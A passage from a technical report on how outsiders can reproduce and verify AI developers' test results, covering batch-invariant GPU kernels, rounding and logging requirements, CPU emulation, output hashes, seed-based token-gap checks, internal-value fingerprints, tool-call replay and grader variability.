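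The kernel also has to treat cached and new tokens alike. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes them separately, the cached tokens take three blocks and the new ones take two, but all 128 together fill exactly four. Separate processing would therefore make the grouping, and so the rounding, depend on how many tokens were cached. Thinking Machines Lab avoids this by putting the new tokens into the cache before the attention kernel runs.

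DeepSeek's engineers chose a different design for attention. One kernel computes each request's sum on a single processor. When the last round of work is too small to fill the GPU, a second kernel, designed to add in exactly the same order as the first, spreads each sum over several processors. For matrix products, they replaced Nvidia's standard library throughout and stopped using split-K in most cases.

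Batch-invariant kernels work in most tests. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the batch had seemed to change a label. The label changed again in 22 of them with vLLM's ordinary kernels and in none with its batch-invariant mode. But Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that the modes in vLLM and SGLang sometimes fail. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave bit-identical scores in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, it gave identical scores in only 193 or 242 of 296 comparisons between batches, depending on the attention software. Some mismatches also appeared when the server cut a long prompt into chunks of different sizes or reused cached work. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as a beta version and doesn't list Gemma 3 among the tested models. A verifier should therefore test the mode on the model in question before treating a mismatch as evidence.

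### What the kernels cost

Published estimates of the slowdown range from "negligible" to more than tenfold. Much of the disagreement arises because some sources report extra time and others report lost throughput. A server that loses 56% of its throughput takes about 2.2 times as long to do the same work. The last column below converts each figure to the time taken relative to ordinary kernels.

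| Source | What it measured | Published figure | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | One matrix-product kernel | About 20% slower | About 1.25× |
| Thinking Machines Lab | A whole run of 1,000 short answers | 26 s rose to 42 s | 1.6× |
| LMSYS | Whole runs of 256 longer answers | 34.35% more time | 1.34× |
| Gond and colleagues | One matrix-product kernel at peak speed | 63% slower | 2.7× |
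| Gond and colleagues | Tokens per second with 11 requests | 56% fewer | 2.2× |
| Zhao and colleagues | One generation step for 32 requests | 19.4 ms rose to 88.4 ms | 4.6× |
| Xin and colleagues | Existing modes in SGLang and vLLM, time per token | 1.67 to 10.3 times | 1.67–10.3× |
| Xin and colleagues | Their own system, time per token | 1.04 to 1.17 times | 1.04–1.17× |

Cankaya says Thinking Machines Lab's approach reduces throughput by about 20%, but that figure covers only the matrix kernel. The whole run took 62% longer, and before the lab improved the attention kernel, it took more than twice as long, at 55 seconds. LMSYS presents its average slowdown of 34.35% as an improvement on the 62%. It probably is, but the two tests used different serving programs and answers of very different lengths. The LMSYS average also leaves out a third attention option, which was 45% to 55% slower.

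Gond and colleagues measured their 56% on a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. SGLang's mode applied to the whole batch, so all 11 answers slowed down. Their 63% is for Thinking Machines Lab's own matrix kernel, tested at the dimensions of one layer in Llama 3.1 8B. That figure looks inconsistent with the original 20%, but the speed of such a kernel depends heavily on the size of the matrices.

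*DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead of invariant attention during generation "negligible" and reports that its matrix kernels match or beat ordinary split-K in most major scenarios. It gives no percentage for either, so these results are hard to compare with the rest. Still, a company that writes kernels for its own model and chips could plausibly do much better than a general-purpose program.

The November 2026 results from Xin and colleagues suggest that outsiders can now come close as well. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving program chooses which kernel to use based on the batch. The existing modes allow only one conservative kernel per operation, whereas their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the values that determine the choice. Their highest figures for the existing modes come from overloaded servers where the queue kept growing,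 but in two comparisons within each system's capacity, those modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. However, Detent needs tuning for the expected traffic, and one model took more than four times as long with the wrong tuning as with the right one.

Another option is to keep the ordinary kernels and control the batch. Qi and colleagues always place a protected request in a batch of the same shape. This added only 0.5% to 0.8% to the response time of a standard set-up, but the guarantee holds only for that batch size. Cankaya avoids any slowdown by recording the batch sizes and replaying them later. Integer arithmetic would remove the dependence on order, but it would also change the model's calculations.

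A developer that wants outsiders to be able to repeat its refusal test could turn on a batch-invariant mode just for that test. Even if it took twice as long, running 10,000 prompts would be a small job for a company that serves millions of users. But the test would then use different kernels from the ones customers get, and Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact set-up that will be deployed. The difference would probably be too small to show in an overall rate of 94.12%, but it could change whether the model refuses one particular prompt about nerve agents.

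## What must be recorded for an outsider to match the values exactly?

A developer that doesn't want to change its kernels can instead record the conditions of each run. Anyone who recreates those conditions should get the same additions in the same order, and therefore the same bits. Cankaya tested this approach for a harder problem than a refusal test, in which rival governments agree to limit AI and want to check each other's data centres. If inspectors have to tolerate small numerical differences, a cheat can exploit this, for example by adding unreported requests to a batch and blaming the changed numbers on rounding.

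Cankaya lists five things to record:

1. The exact model of chip. Chips differ in how they group and round additions, and in how they approximate functions such as exponentials.
2. The exact weights, in the format the developer deployed. Developers often compress weights to fewer bits to save memory, which changes the numbers that go into every sum.
3. How the developer split the model across chips, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer. When several chips share a sum, the split determines the order of addition.
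4. The versions of all the software, including any custom kernels. The software decides which kernel runs and how that kernel adds.
5. The batch size at every pass through the model, because the software may choose a different kernel for a different batch size.

Logging the batch size takes just one whole number per pass.

### What the experiments found

Cankaya rented Nvidia GPUs from two cloud providers and ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another open-source program for running models. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Two runs can produce the same words despite small numerical differences, so Cankaya compared the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. Where the software allowed it, Cankaya also compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token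 inside its layers. When comparing how a model wrote answers under different conditions, Cankaya made every run continue from the same tokens, so that one changed word couldn't affect the rest.

In one test with the conditions fixed, seven GPU products each ran a Qwen model with 7 billion weights ten times on the same prompt, and each product's values were identical across its ten runs. The H100 and the newer H200 also produced the same values as each other, so a verifier can sometimes use a different product from the developer's. But the A100 and the A40 produced different values, even though both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, so the record needs the exact product name.

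Atomic adds were the only source of true randomness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose weights use a 4-bit integer format, was the only model whose results varied under fixed conditions. Cankaya reproduced the problem in a smaller Qwen model with compressed weights. Its runs matched exactly with a kernel called Marlin, but diverged when Cankaya switched Marlin off and vLLM fell back to a kernel that uses atomic adds. The record should therefore name the kernel as well as the compression format.

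Only some software updates changed the results. On an A100, versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, gave identical bits. The 1% to 5% change in internal values came between versions 11.8 and 12.1. Cankaya attributes the change to updates that made cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source library for matrix products, pick different kernels.

A library version can also contain a mistake. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) multiplied matrices of ones, so each result should have equaled the number of terms in the sum. On Nvidia's GB300 chip, with 8,648 terms, cuBLAS 13.1 left out the last eight and returned 8,640. Version 12.8.5 got that sum right but dropped eight terms from a sum of 57,608. The error probably affects few models, because PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building them, doesn't reach the faulty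 kernel through its ordinary matrix function. But if a run did use the faulty kernel, a verifier who installed a corrected version would fail to match it. Yang and colleagues also warn that a driver update can change results, because the driver compiles some kernels when a program loads. The record should therefore include the driver version as well as the library version.

Some conditions did not change the values. Cankaya ran a Mistral model on one, two and four GPUs, giving each GPU a different set of layers, and the results stayed the same because the GPUs only pass finished numbers to each other. An earlier post on this research, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, reports that running other jobs on the same GPU at the same time had no effect either.

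Changing the batch size made no difference while the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. During generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave bit-identical results, though less often as the text grew longer. Prompts in a refusal test are usually much shorter than 4,000 tokens, so the developer should log the batch sizes.

If the server reads one user's prompt and writes another user's answer in the same pass, Cankaya would also record what each request was doing and how long it was. The log should also show how the server split long prompts into chunks and reused cached work, given the mismatches that Qin and colleagues found.

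With batch-invariant kernels like DeepSeek's, the developer doesn't need to keep a batch log. But the outputs then contain no trace of unreported requests, which makes a treaty harder to police. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on the batch, so that unreported requests would affect the outputs.

### Recording how the model picked each token

Cankaya's list covers how the scores are computed but not how a token is chosen from them, which has its own settings. Suppose a model starting its answer to a harmful prompt gives "I" a probability of 60%, "Sorry" 30% and "Sure" 10%. One way to choose is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick "I" if it is below 0.6, "Sorry" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "Sure" if it is above 0.9. A draw of 0.93 selects "Sure", which probably starts a harmful answer.

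At a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and the same draw selects "Sorry". A cut-off can have the same effect. Top-k = 2 keeps only the two most likely tokens, and top-p = 0.9 keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Either one removes "Sure" here. A verifier with the right weights and seed but the wrong cut-off could therefore get a refusal where the original run gave a harmful answer.

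The seed is useful only with the method that turns it into random numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed gives different random numbers on Nvidia's GPUs, Apple's GPUs and ordinary processors. Even on one GPU, the way the chip divides the work can determine which number goes where. They use a generator that computes each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on the hardware or on the numbers before it.

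The record should also contain the prompt as token numbers, because the visible text is only part of what the model receives. Software usually wraps the text in a template with markers that show who is speaking, often adds the developer's standing instructions, and then splits everything into tokens. Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, the documentation for a program that produces repeatable answers, describes a template setting that switches a model's step-by-step reasoning on or off. Changing this setting changes the model's input, even though the user sees the same question. If the model uses tools, such as a web search, the developer also has to record exactly what each tool returned, since the same search may return something different later.

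### Predicting a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor

A verifier may not have the developer's type of chip, so Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit a GPU would produce. It emulates a GPU running Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights and 36 layers, by imitating the GPU's rounding at each step.

Most of the computation is in matrix products, which a GPU computes in circuits called tensor cores. On an A100, a tensor core adds eight products and the running total at once. It lines up all nine numbers with the largest of them, cuts off any bits that fall outside a 26-bit window, adds what remains as whole numbers and cuts the result down to a 32-bit number. The emulator follows exactly the same steps, with different settings for other chips. Because the size of the running total affects which bits the chip cuts off, the emulator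 must also add the groups of eight products in the same order as the kernel.

GPUs approximate functions such as exponentials using tables built into the chip. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through a real GPU and saved the outputs, which take up 4 gigabytes for the exponential alone. The emulator also rounds to 16 bits wherever the software does, and reproduces each place where the compiler merged a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.

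The emulator's first version imitated CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source collection of matrix kernels. Most people's software uses cuBLAS, which often adds numbers in a different order. For a 256-token text on an L40 GPU, 42.1% of the outputs of one feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) differed from cuBLAS's. Cankaya then queried cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for each matrix size and added this catalogue to the emulator. The emulator then matched cuBLAS at every tested length on the A100 and L40S, and from 250 tokens upwards on the H100.

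In the largest test of attention, the emulator matched the GPU on all 71 million values for a 4,000-token text. A pass through all 36 layers also matched on an A100. The 71 million values come from a single attention block in one model, so they are limited evidence about other models. They are much better evidence that Cankaya has understood the rounding in that block, because one wrong assumption would probably have caused many mismatches.

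The emulator covers only Nvidia chips and dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most leading models instead send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Cankaya found that several expert-based models gave repeatable results on real GPUs. The code of one contained no new kind of arithmetic, so extending the emulator looks feasible, but Cankaya has not done it. The emulator does not cover training either. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of stretches of fine-tuning (further training) for models with 7 to 14 billion weights, but on the same type of chip and with the same software.

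Another gap was a family of undocumented cuBLAS kernels on the H100. With a text of 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one operation were wrong because the emulator didn't add numbers the way those kernels do. Yang and colleagues have since found a way to work out how the kernels add. They fill a sum with zeros except for a large number, its negative and a tiny number. If the large number is added to a total that already contains the tiny one, the tiny one is lost to rounding and the sum is zero. If the two large numbers cancel in a separate group, the tiny one remains. By moving the numbers to different positions in the sum, they could see where each group began and ended.

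Yang and colleagues then wrote kernels that add in the same order. On a GB300, these matched cuBLAS for 110,753 of 110,813 randomly chosen matrix sizes, and the other 60 were cases of the dropped-terms bug. The method also worked on the H100. It doesn't yet give verifiers a complete emulator, because the new kernels run on GPUs and they treat attention only in theory.

### A hash of one late value

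Matching tokens is a fairly weak check on the arithmetic, because many small changes to it don't change the tokens. Comparing internal values is much stricter, but storing them all is impractical. For one block and one text, the 71 million values in Cankaya's test would take about 143 megabytes at 16 bits each. Cankaya proposes that the developer keep a hash of a single late result, such as the last layer's output for the last token of a long text.

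One hash of the final output can cover most of the computation because each layer builds on the one before it and attention draws on all the earlier tokens. The output therefore depends on the whole prompt, most of the weights and nearly every sum along the way. If one of those sums rounds differently, the difference usually spreads and changes at least one bit of the output, which produces a completely different hash.

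A matching hash is very strong evidence that the computations agree, but it doesn't guarantee that every intermediate bit did, because later rounding can occasionally erase a tiny difference. The hash also doesn't cover the last layer's outputs for earlier tokens, which the model uses only to choose the next token, so the verifier has to check those choices against the recorded tokens. A mismatched hash doesn't show how large the error is, because one flipped bit and an entirely different model both produce a hash unrelated to the original.

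### Operators that give equal bits on different chips

Programmers can also avoid the need for matching hardware or emulation by writing operators, the basic steps of a model such as matrix products, so that they return the same bits on every supported chip. Gensyn, a decentralised computing company, has built a library of these operators called RepOps. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains how RepOps multiplies matrices. Each number in the result is a separate sum, so the chip can work on many sums at once, but it always adds the terms within each sum from first to last. Multiplying large matrices involves enough separate sums to keep a GPU fairly busy.

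Matching the values exactly depends on more than the order of addition. Donaghy and colleagues explain that Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. RepOps makes every chip replace them with zero. Chips can also compute a × b + c with either one rounding or two. Donaghy and colleagues describe a version of RepOps that always rounds twice, while Gensyn's *Internals*, which documents the current software, describes one that rounds once. Either rule works if every chip follows it, but the two rules may give different results.

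The record must include the software version. Gensyn's *Receipts* describes the file, called a receipt, that the company's program produces after each run. It contains hashes of the prompt, settings and output tokens, and an identifier for the model version. *Receipts* warns that receipts from earlier releases may fail when someone re-runs them with version 0.8.0. The receipt lists the chip for information only, and the final hash excludes it because the result should be the same on any supported chip.

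The slowdown from RepOps varies widely. In Arun and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with a billion weights took 58% longer to run with RepOps on an A100, and 218% longer on a T4, a GPU with less memory. An 8-billion-weight model took 98% longer on a larger A100. These comparisons used 32-bit arithmetic, which is already slower than the 16-bit arithmetic most developers use. Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with well-optimised 16-bit software when training Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. On one server, RepOps was 12.2 times slower at 16 bits. With 8-bit integers and six servers, it was 5.2 times slower. RepOps lets anyone replay any single step of the training on a home computer and compare the result with the published hashes.

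A developer could tolerate a fivefold slowdown for 10,000 prompts. A bigger problem may be that parts of Gensyn's program are proprietary, so the verifier has to trust code they can't read. *RepDL* (2025) describes an open-source library that also fixes the order of addition and rounds functions such as exponentials the same way on every chip.

Whole-number arithmetic is another option. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) applies it to a model that outlines objects in images. On a test image, the integer version produced exactly the same 65,536-pixel outline as the ordinary version, although their scores differed by up to 0.049. Such differences might be more likely to change a language model's output, because its candidate tokens can be nearly tied.

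### A worked record for one prompt

Suppose the developer reports that its model refused prompt 3,107 of the 10,000. A verifier who has the weights and the same type of chip wants to check this. The record might look like this, with all values invented:

| Item | Entry for prompt 3,107 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the 8-bit files that the developer deployed |
| Chips | Eight Nvidia H100 SXM GPUs |
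| Split | Every layer shared across all eight GPUs, for both prompt and answer |
| Software | vLLM 0.11.2, PyTorch 2.9.0 and CUDA 12.8, plus the driver, attention software and any custom kernels |
| Input | 212 token numbers, including the template markers |
| Batches | Pass 1: this prompt alone, nothing cached. Passes 2–61: 32 requests. Passes 62–140: 31 requests |
| Token choice | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, no top-k, seed 42, name and version of the random-number generator |
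| Stopping rule | End marker or 512 tokens, whichever comes first |
| Output | 140 token numbers, ending with the end marker |
| Late value | Hash of the last layer's output in pass 140 |
| Label | "Refusal", with a similar record for the judge model |

The batch log for the whole test would be less than 6 megabytes if every answer took 140 passes and the log stored a four-byte number for each pass.

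The verifier then works through these steps:

1. Hash the weights and the record, and compare the results with the developer's published commitments.
2. Install the listed software on the listed chips and run the prompt several times under fixed conditions. If these runs disagree with each other, find the cause, such as an atomic add or faulty memory, before comparing anything with the developer's record.
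3. Feed in the 212 token numbers and recreate the batches. Filler text can stand in for other users' requests, because their content never affected the results in Cankaya's tests. Matching their lengths is a sensible precaution.
4. Go through the answer one token at a time, repeating each random draw and comparing the chosen token with the recorded one. Continue from the recorded token even after a mismatch, so that later comparisons still mean something. Processing the finished answer in a single pass would be faster, but it could change the order of addition.
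5. Hash the last layer's output in pass 140 and compare it with the recorded hash.
6. Re-run the judge model on the recorded answer and compare the label.

If the late hash matches but token 57 doesn't, the model's arithmetic was probably right, and the verifier should check the seed, temperature and cut-offs. If all the tokens match but the hash doesn't, the most likely cause is a small numerical difference, for example from a different batch size or library version. Wrong weights or a wrong template would usually cause large differences from the first token onwards.

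The developer can repeat the run and supply a hash of each operator's inputs and outputs to show exactly where two runs diverge. Arun and colleagues designed this procedure to settle disputes when two computers report different results for the same job. A referee finds the first operator where the two sides' hashes differ. If the input hashes match but the output hashes don't, the referee recomputes only that operator, which takes far less computing power than running the whole model.

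The verifier can also change one condition at a time. If a batch of 31 fails but a batch of 32 reproduces every bit, the developer's log has probably left out a request. This check works only with matching chips or an accurate emulator. Cankaya tested how well a verifier using an H100 could detect wrong settings when the developer had used an A100. The test divided the difference under a wrong setting by the difference caused by the change of chip alone. The ratio was 21 to 27 for a different compression format and 5 to 10.5 for different attention software, so both were easy to detect. For a wrong batch size it was 1.03 to 1.08, too close to 1 to detect.

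Even after the verifier finds the operation that differs, the cause may be unclear. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, notes that a mismatch can come from cheating, but also from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or a mistake in the checking software. Treating every glitch as fraud would soon wreck the agreement, but the check will do little to deter cheating if the developer can dismiss every mismatch as a glitch. Cankaya recommends identifying common causes of false alarms in advance and agreeing on how much more the developer must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

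## What can a re-run show when an exact match is impossible?

A verifier needs the developer's chips, software and batch log, or an accurate imitation of them, to get an exact match, and may have none of these. The test may also have relied on a web page that has since changed, or the developer may have published only the final score. A re-run can still provide evidence, but the verifier has to decide how much difference between the results to accept.

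### Comparing tokens across different chips

Suppose the verifier has the weights but owns A100s, while the developer used H200s. Regenerating the answers and comparing the texts would tell the verifier very little. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that in Yuan and colleagues' tests, reasoning models' answers diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem. The verifier therefore needs a way to distinguish differences caused by rounding from those caused by a different model.

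Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the random seed for this. vLLM and most other modern serving programs choose a token by adding a random amount, multiplied by the temperature, to every token's score and picking the highest total. The odds are the same as if the program drew a number between 0 and 1 and compared it with the probabilities. Once the seed fixes the random amounts, almost nothing is left to chance. The check works as follows:

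1. Both sides agree on the weights, number format, temperature, cut-offs and seed.
2. The developer generates the answers and hands over the tokens.
3. The verifier feeds each prompt and its recorded answer through the model in a single pass, which gives scores for every position. This typically processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them.
4. At each position, the verifier adds the random amounts from the seed and finds the token it would have picked.
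5. The verifier subtracts the recorded token's total from the total of its own pick. This gap is zero if the two tokens are the same. If the cut-offs exclude the recorded token, the gap is infinite, so the verifier caps it.
6. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold.

For example, suppose the verifier's model gives "Sorry" a score of 12.02 and "Sure" 11.19, and the seed adds 0.30 and 1.40. The totals are 12.32 and 12.59, so the verifier picks "Sure". If the developer's record has "Sorry" at that position, the gap is 0.27. A rounding difference of 0.01 is too small to explain that mismatch, but it could explain one if the totals were 12.585 and 12.590. Rounding changes the choice only at near-ties, as *MarginGate* (2026) confirmed for changes caused by batching, so honest mismatches should mostly have small gaps.

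To set the threshold, the verifier runs the model honestly on several acceptable set-ups and measures how large the average gap gets. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, varying the type and number of GPUs and the serving software. They then introduced deliberate faults and tested how well the gaps separated faulty runs from honest ones, focusing on thresholds that would wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

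They report that over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs, although the figure was lower for some set-ups of the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are its results when the verifier used a single H200 and vLLM:

| What the developer ran | Tokens that matched | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, four H200s | 98% | 0.00 |
| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Honest, Hugging Face software on an H200 | 95% | 0.06 |
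| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.00 |
| Cache of earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 96% | 0.02 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 |

Even with the wrong seed, 85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token has nearly all the probability. A single short answer is therefore weak evidence, and the verifier has to combine many tokens. With 300 tokens, a randomly chosen batch from the 4-bit model had a larger average gap than a randomly chosen honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting the 4-bit model almost perfectly, with false alarms below 1%, took about 1,000 tokens, and doing the same for the compressed cache took several thousand.

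The small temperature change was much harder to detect. After 10,000 tokens, the test ranked a faulty batch above an honest one only 77% of the time, and with false alarms below 1% it did no better than chance. As the table shows, an honest run on an A100 differed from the H200 verifier more often than an H200 run at the wrong temperature did, so any threshold that accepted the A100 run also accepted the one at the wrong temperature. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the developer, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

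The verifier also has to decide which set-ups count as honest. The Hugging Face run used the right weights and settings, but its average gap was slightly larger than the 4-bit model's. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest group for this model and say it is up to the user whether such a difference is acceptable. *IMMACULATE* instead measures each run's distance from an idealised run in full-precision arithmetic. Rounding errors in honest runs should then produce a predictable spread of distances, whichever chip is used.

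If the 10,000 answers in the invented refusal test averaged 140 tokens, the verifier would have 1.4 million tokens, which is plenty. But an acceptable average gap doesn't show that every answer is genuine, and a developer that wanted a better refusal rate might need to change only a few dozen answers. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar problem, a bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed chips, the average gap didn't reveal the bug. When they looked only at the largest gaps, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier worried about a few altered refusals should therefore examine the largest gaps as well as the average.

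This kind of check is already practical for models with public weights. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, so they didn't need a shared seed. Groq's results were close to those of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' results differed more, but two of them were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest company could pass this test by running the model it advertises only when a customer sets the temperature to zero.

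### Comparing internal values

Another method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), compares numbers from inside the model. Once every 32 tokens, the developer saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Each fingerprint takes up only 258 bytes. The verifier passes the recorded text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the values are close enough to those in the fingerprints.

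TOPLOC's thresholds are fixed, and one allows no more than 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent. In honest runs with different GPUs and attention software, at most 28 differed. When Ong and colleagues added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, the number of differing exponents rose to at least 67. In these tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or number format without a false alarm. The margin was small for 8-bit arithmetic, though, and the researchers expect subtle changes to a prompt or slight further training to be much harder to detect.

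Karvonen and colleagues also developed a fingerprint that compresses the internal values by multiplying them by a random matrix. It needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy, and it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens.

Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model generated the recorded tokens. A developer could write "I can't help with that" under all 10,000 prompts, run the real model over the text and save the resulting values. The fingerprints would match because the model did process that text, even though it might have answered the prompts differently.

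Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *INTELLECT-2*, when they trained a 32-billion-weight model using answers generated on strangers' computers. They used TOPLOC and added checks on how the tokens were chosen. If an answer stopped before the maximum length, they required that the model had given the end marker a probability above 10%. They also checked the probabilities of the chosen tokens, because text from a smaller model would include unusually many tokens to which the large model assigned a very low probability.

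Such checks might catch 10,000 identical refusals. They would probably miss a developer that generated ten real answers to each prompt and kept the safest, since every answer would be a plausible sample from the model. A shared seed prevents this if the developer can't choose it. Jaghouar and colleagues used a formula to assign problems to each computer so that nobody could pick the easy ones. A test could assign its seeds in a similar way.

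Any tolerance wide enough to allow legitimate differences also lets a dishonest developer make changes of the same size. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) tested a set of checks for kernels that use 8-bit weights by introducing five kinds of plausible mistake into the last step of the calculation, where the kernel rescales and rounds the result. Four of them passed every check in every layer tested. Those four each moved a result by at most one step in BF16, which was also the smallest tolerance that would allow for legitimate rounding differences.

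Chen removed the need for a tolerance by compressing models using only powers of two as scaling factors. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent, so it causes no rounding. In three models compressed this way, two kernels that had previously disagreed gave identical answers to all eight test prompts. The models' ability to predict text barely changed.

### Tests that use tools, web pages or graders

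A refusal test needs only text, but a test of hacking ability might let the model search the web and run code. During a re-run, the verifier has to give the model each tool response from the developer's record. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for restarting long tasks after a failure, keeps such a record. For each tool call, it saves the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value and any error. For each model call, it saves the messages, the settings, the descriptions of the available tools and the response. During a replay, it returns the saved result without calling the tool.

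How much a replay proves depends on which parts run again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that lets a programmer choose which responses come from the record and which parts run live. When everything came from the record, 20 replays gave bit-for-bit identical results, but the software never called a model. That kind of replay can show that the harness computes the reported score from the transcript. To check the model's behaviour as well, the verifier has to run the model live and take only the tool results from the record.

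During a re-run, a live model may make a tool call that the record doesn't cover. If it searches for "router default password" when the original run searched for "router manual", there is no saved result to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends setting an explicit rule for such calls in advance. For example, the verifier could stop and count a mismatch. Token-by-token checking avoids the problem because the verifier always continues from the recorded text and never has to answer a new search.

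The harness must also stay the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* lists the prompt, the tool definitions, the code that interprets the model's output, the stopping rule and the state of the environment. If the model can delete files or change a database, the harness has to restore them before each attempt. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents may do with tools, records the versions of the harness, the test data and the software container, as well as the grader model, its temperature and a hash of its instructions. With these fixed, a verifier can repeat the test the developer ran, though a better harness might have improved the model's performance.

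If a model runs on a company's servers and the verifier can't obtain its weights, the company may have changed the model since the test. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. *PACE* likewise labels fresh model calls a "non-deterministic replication" and reports them separately from replays of stored responses.

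A replay can't show that the recorded responses are real, because feeding back a saved value tests only whether the rest of the run is consistent with it (Alimoğlu, 2026, *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*). A developer could invent a web page that made its model look cautious, and the replay would not reveal that the page was fake.

Alimoğlu also tested a verifier that can compare only the meaning of answers. A language model answered general-knowledge questions, and a small embedding model measured the distance between answers, with similar texts scoring close to zero. The verifier re-ran the language model several times and accepted the recorded answer if its median distance from the new ones was at most 0.608, a threshold Alimoğlu had chosen using 15 questions. On 15 other questions, the verifier accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers and rejected 104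 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

The check missed most false answers to the right question. Alimoğlu had a model write 29 confident but wrong answers, and 26 passed when the verifier re-ran the model once, and 27 when it did so five times. One that passed reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, but its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115 because both texts were about the same battles. Extra re-runs give a better estimate of the distance, but they can't catch a false answer whose true distance is below the threshold.

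Changing the threshold helped much more. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart, so 0.608 was far too high for most questions. Alimoğlu's alternative sets a separate threshold for each question, equal to the average distance between the re-runs plus one standard deviation. With five re-runs, it caught 19 of the 29 false answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. The best single threshold that also accepted all the honest answers caught only 9, even though Alimoğlu picked it after seeing the results.

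The number of re-runs still matters somewhat, because with three the new rule wrongly rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. With five, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, because the test included only 15 honest answers. Passing this kind of comparison is weak evidence that an answer is genuine, since 10 of the 29 false answers still passed. The comparison would be a particularly poor way to check refusals, because a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is about the same subject as an actual recipe.

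A grader model adds its own variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the better of two saved answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times per prompt at temperature 0. The model's verdict on a prompt changed 6.4% of the time on average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

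Judging whether a response is a refusal is probably easier than choosing between two good answers, so these rates may be too high for the refusal test. But even a 1% rate would change about 100 of the 10,000 labels, while Kadadekar's results imply that changes in batching would change roughly 16. The developer should therefore save each label as well as each response. The verifier can then check the model's responses separately from the labels, and re-run the grader on the saved responses instead of new ones.

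If the grader's weights are public, the verifier can try to reproduce its labels exactly. Otherwise, people can read a sample of the responses it labelled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing results. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Both recommendations seem just as useful for refusal tests, which the guidance excludes, as for the tests of ability it covers.

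Keeping the grader fixed also preserves its mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, used a fixed grading program to score six companies' models on questions about financial documents. People later audited answers without knowing their source and found that several of the conclusions depended on how the program graded.

### When only the score can be compared

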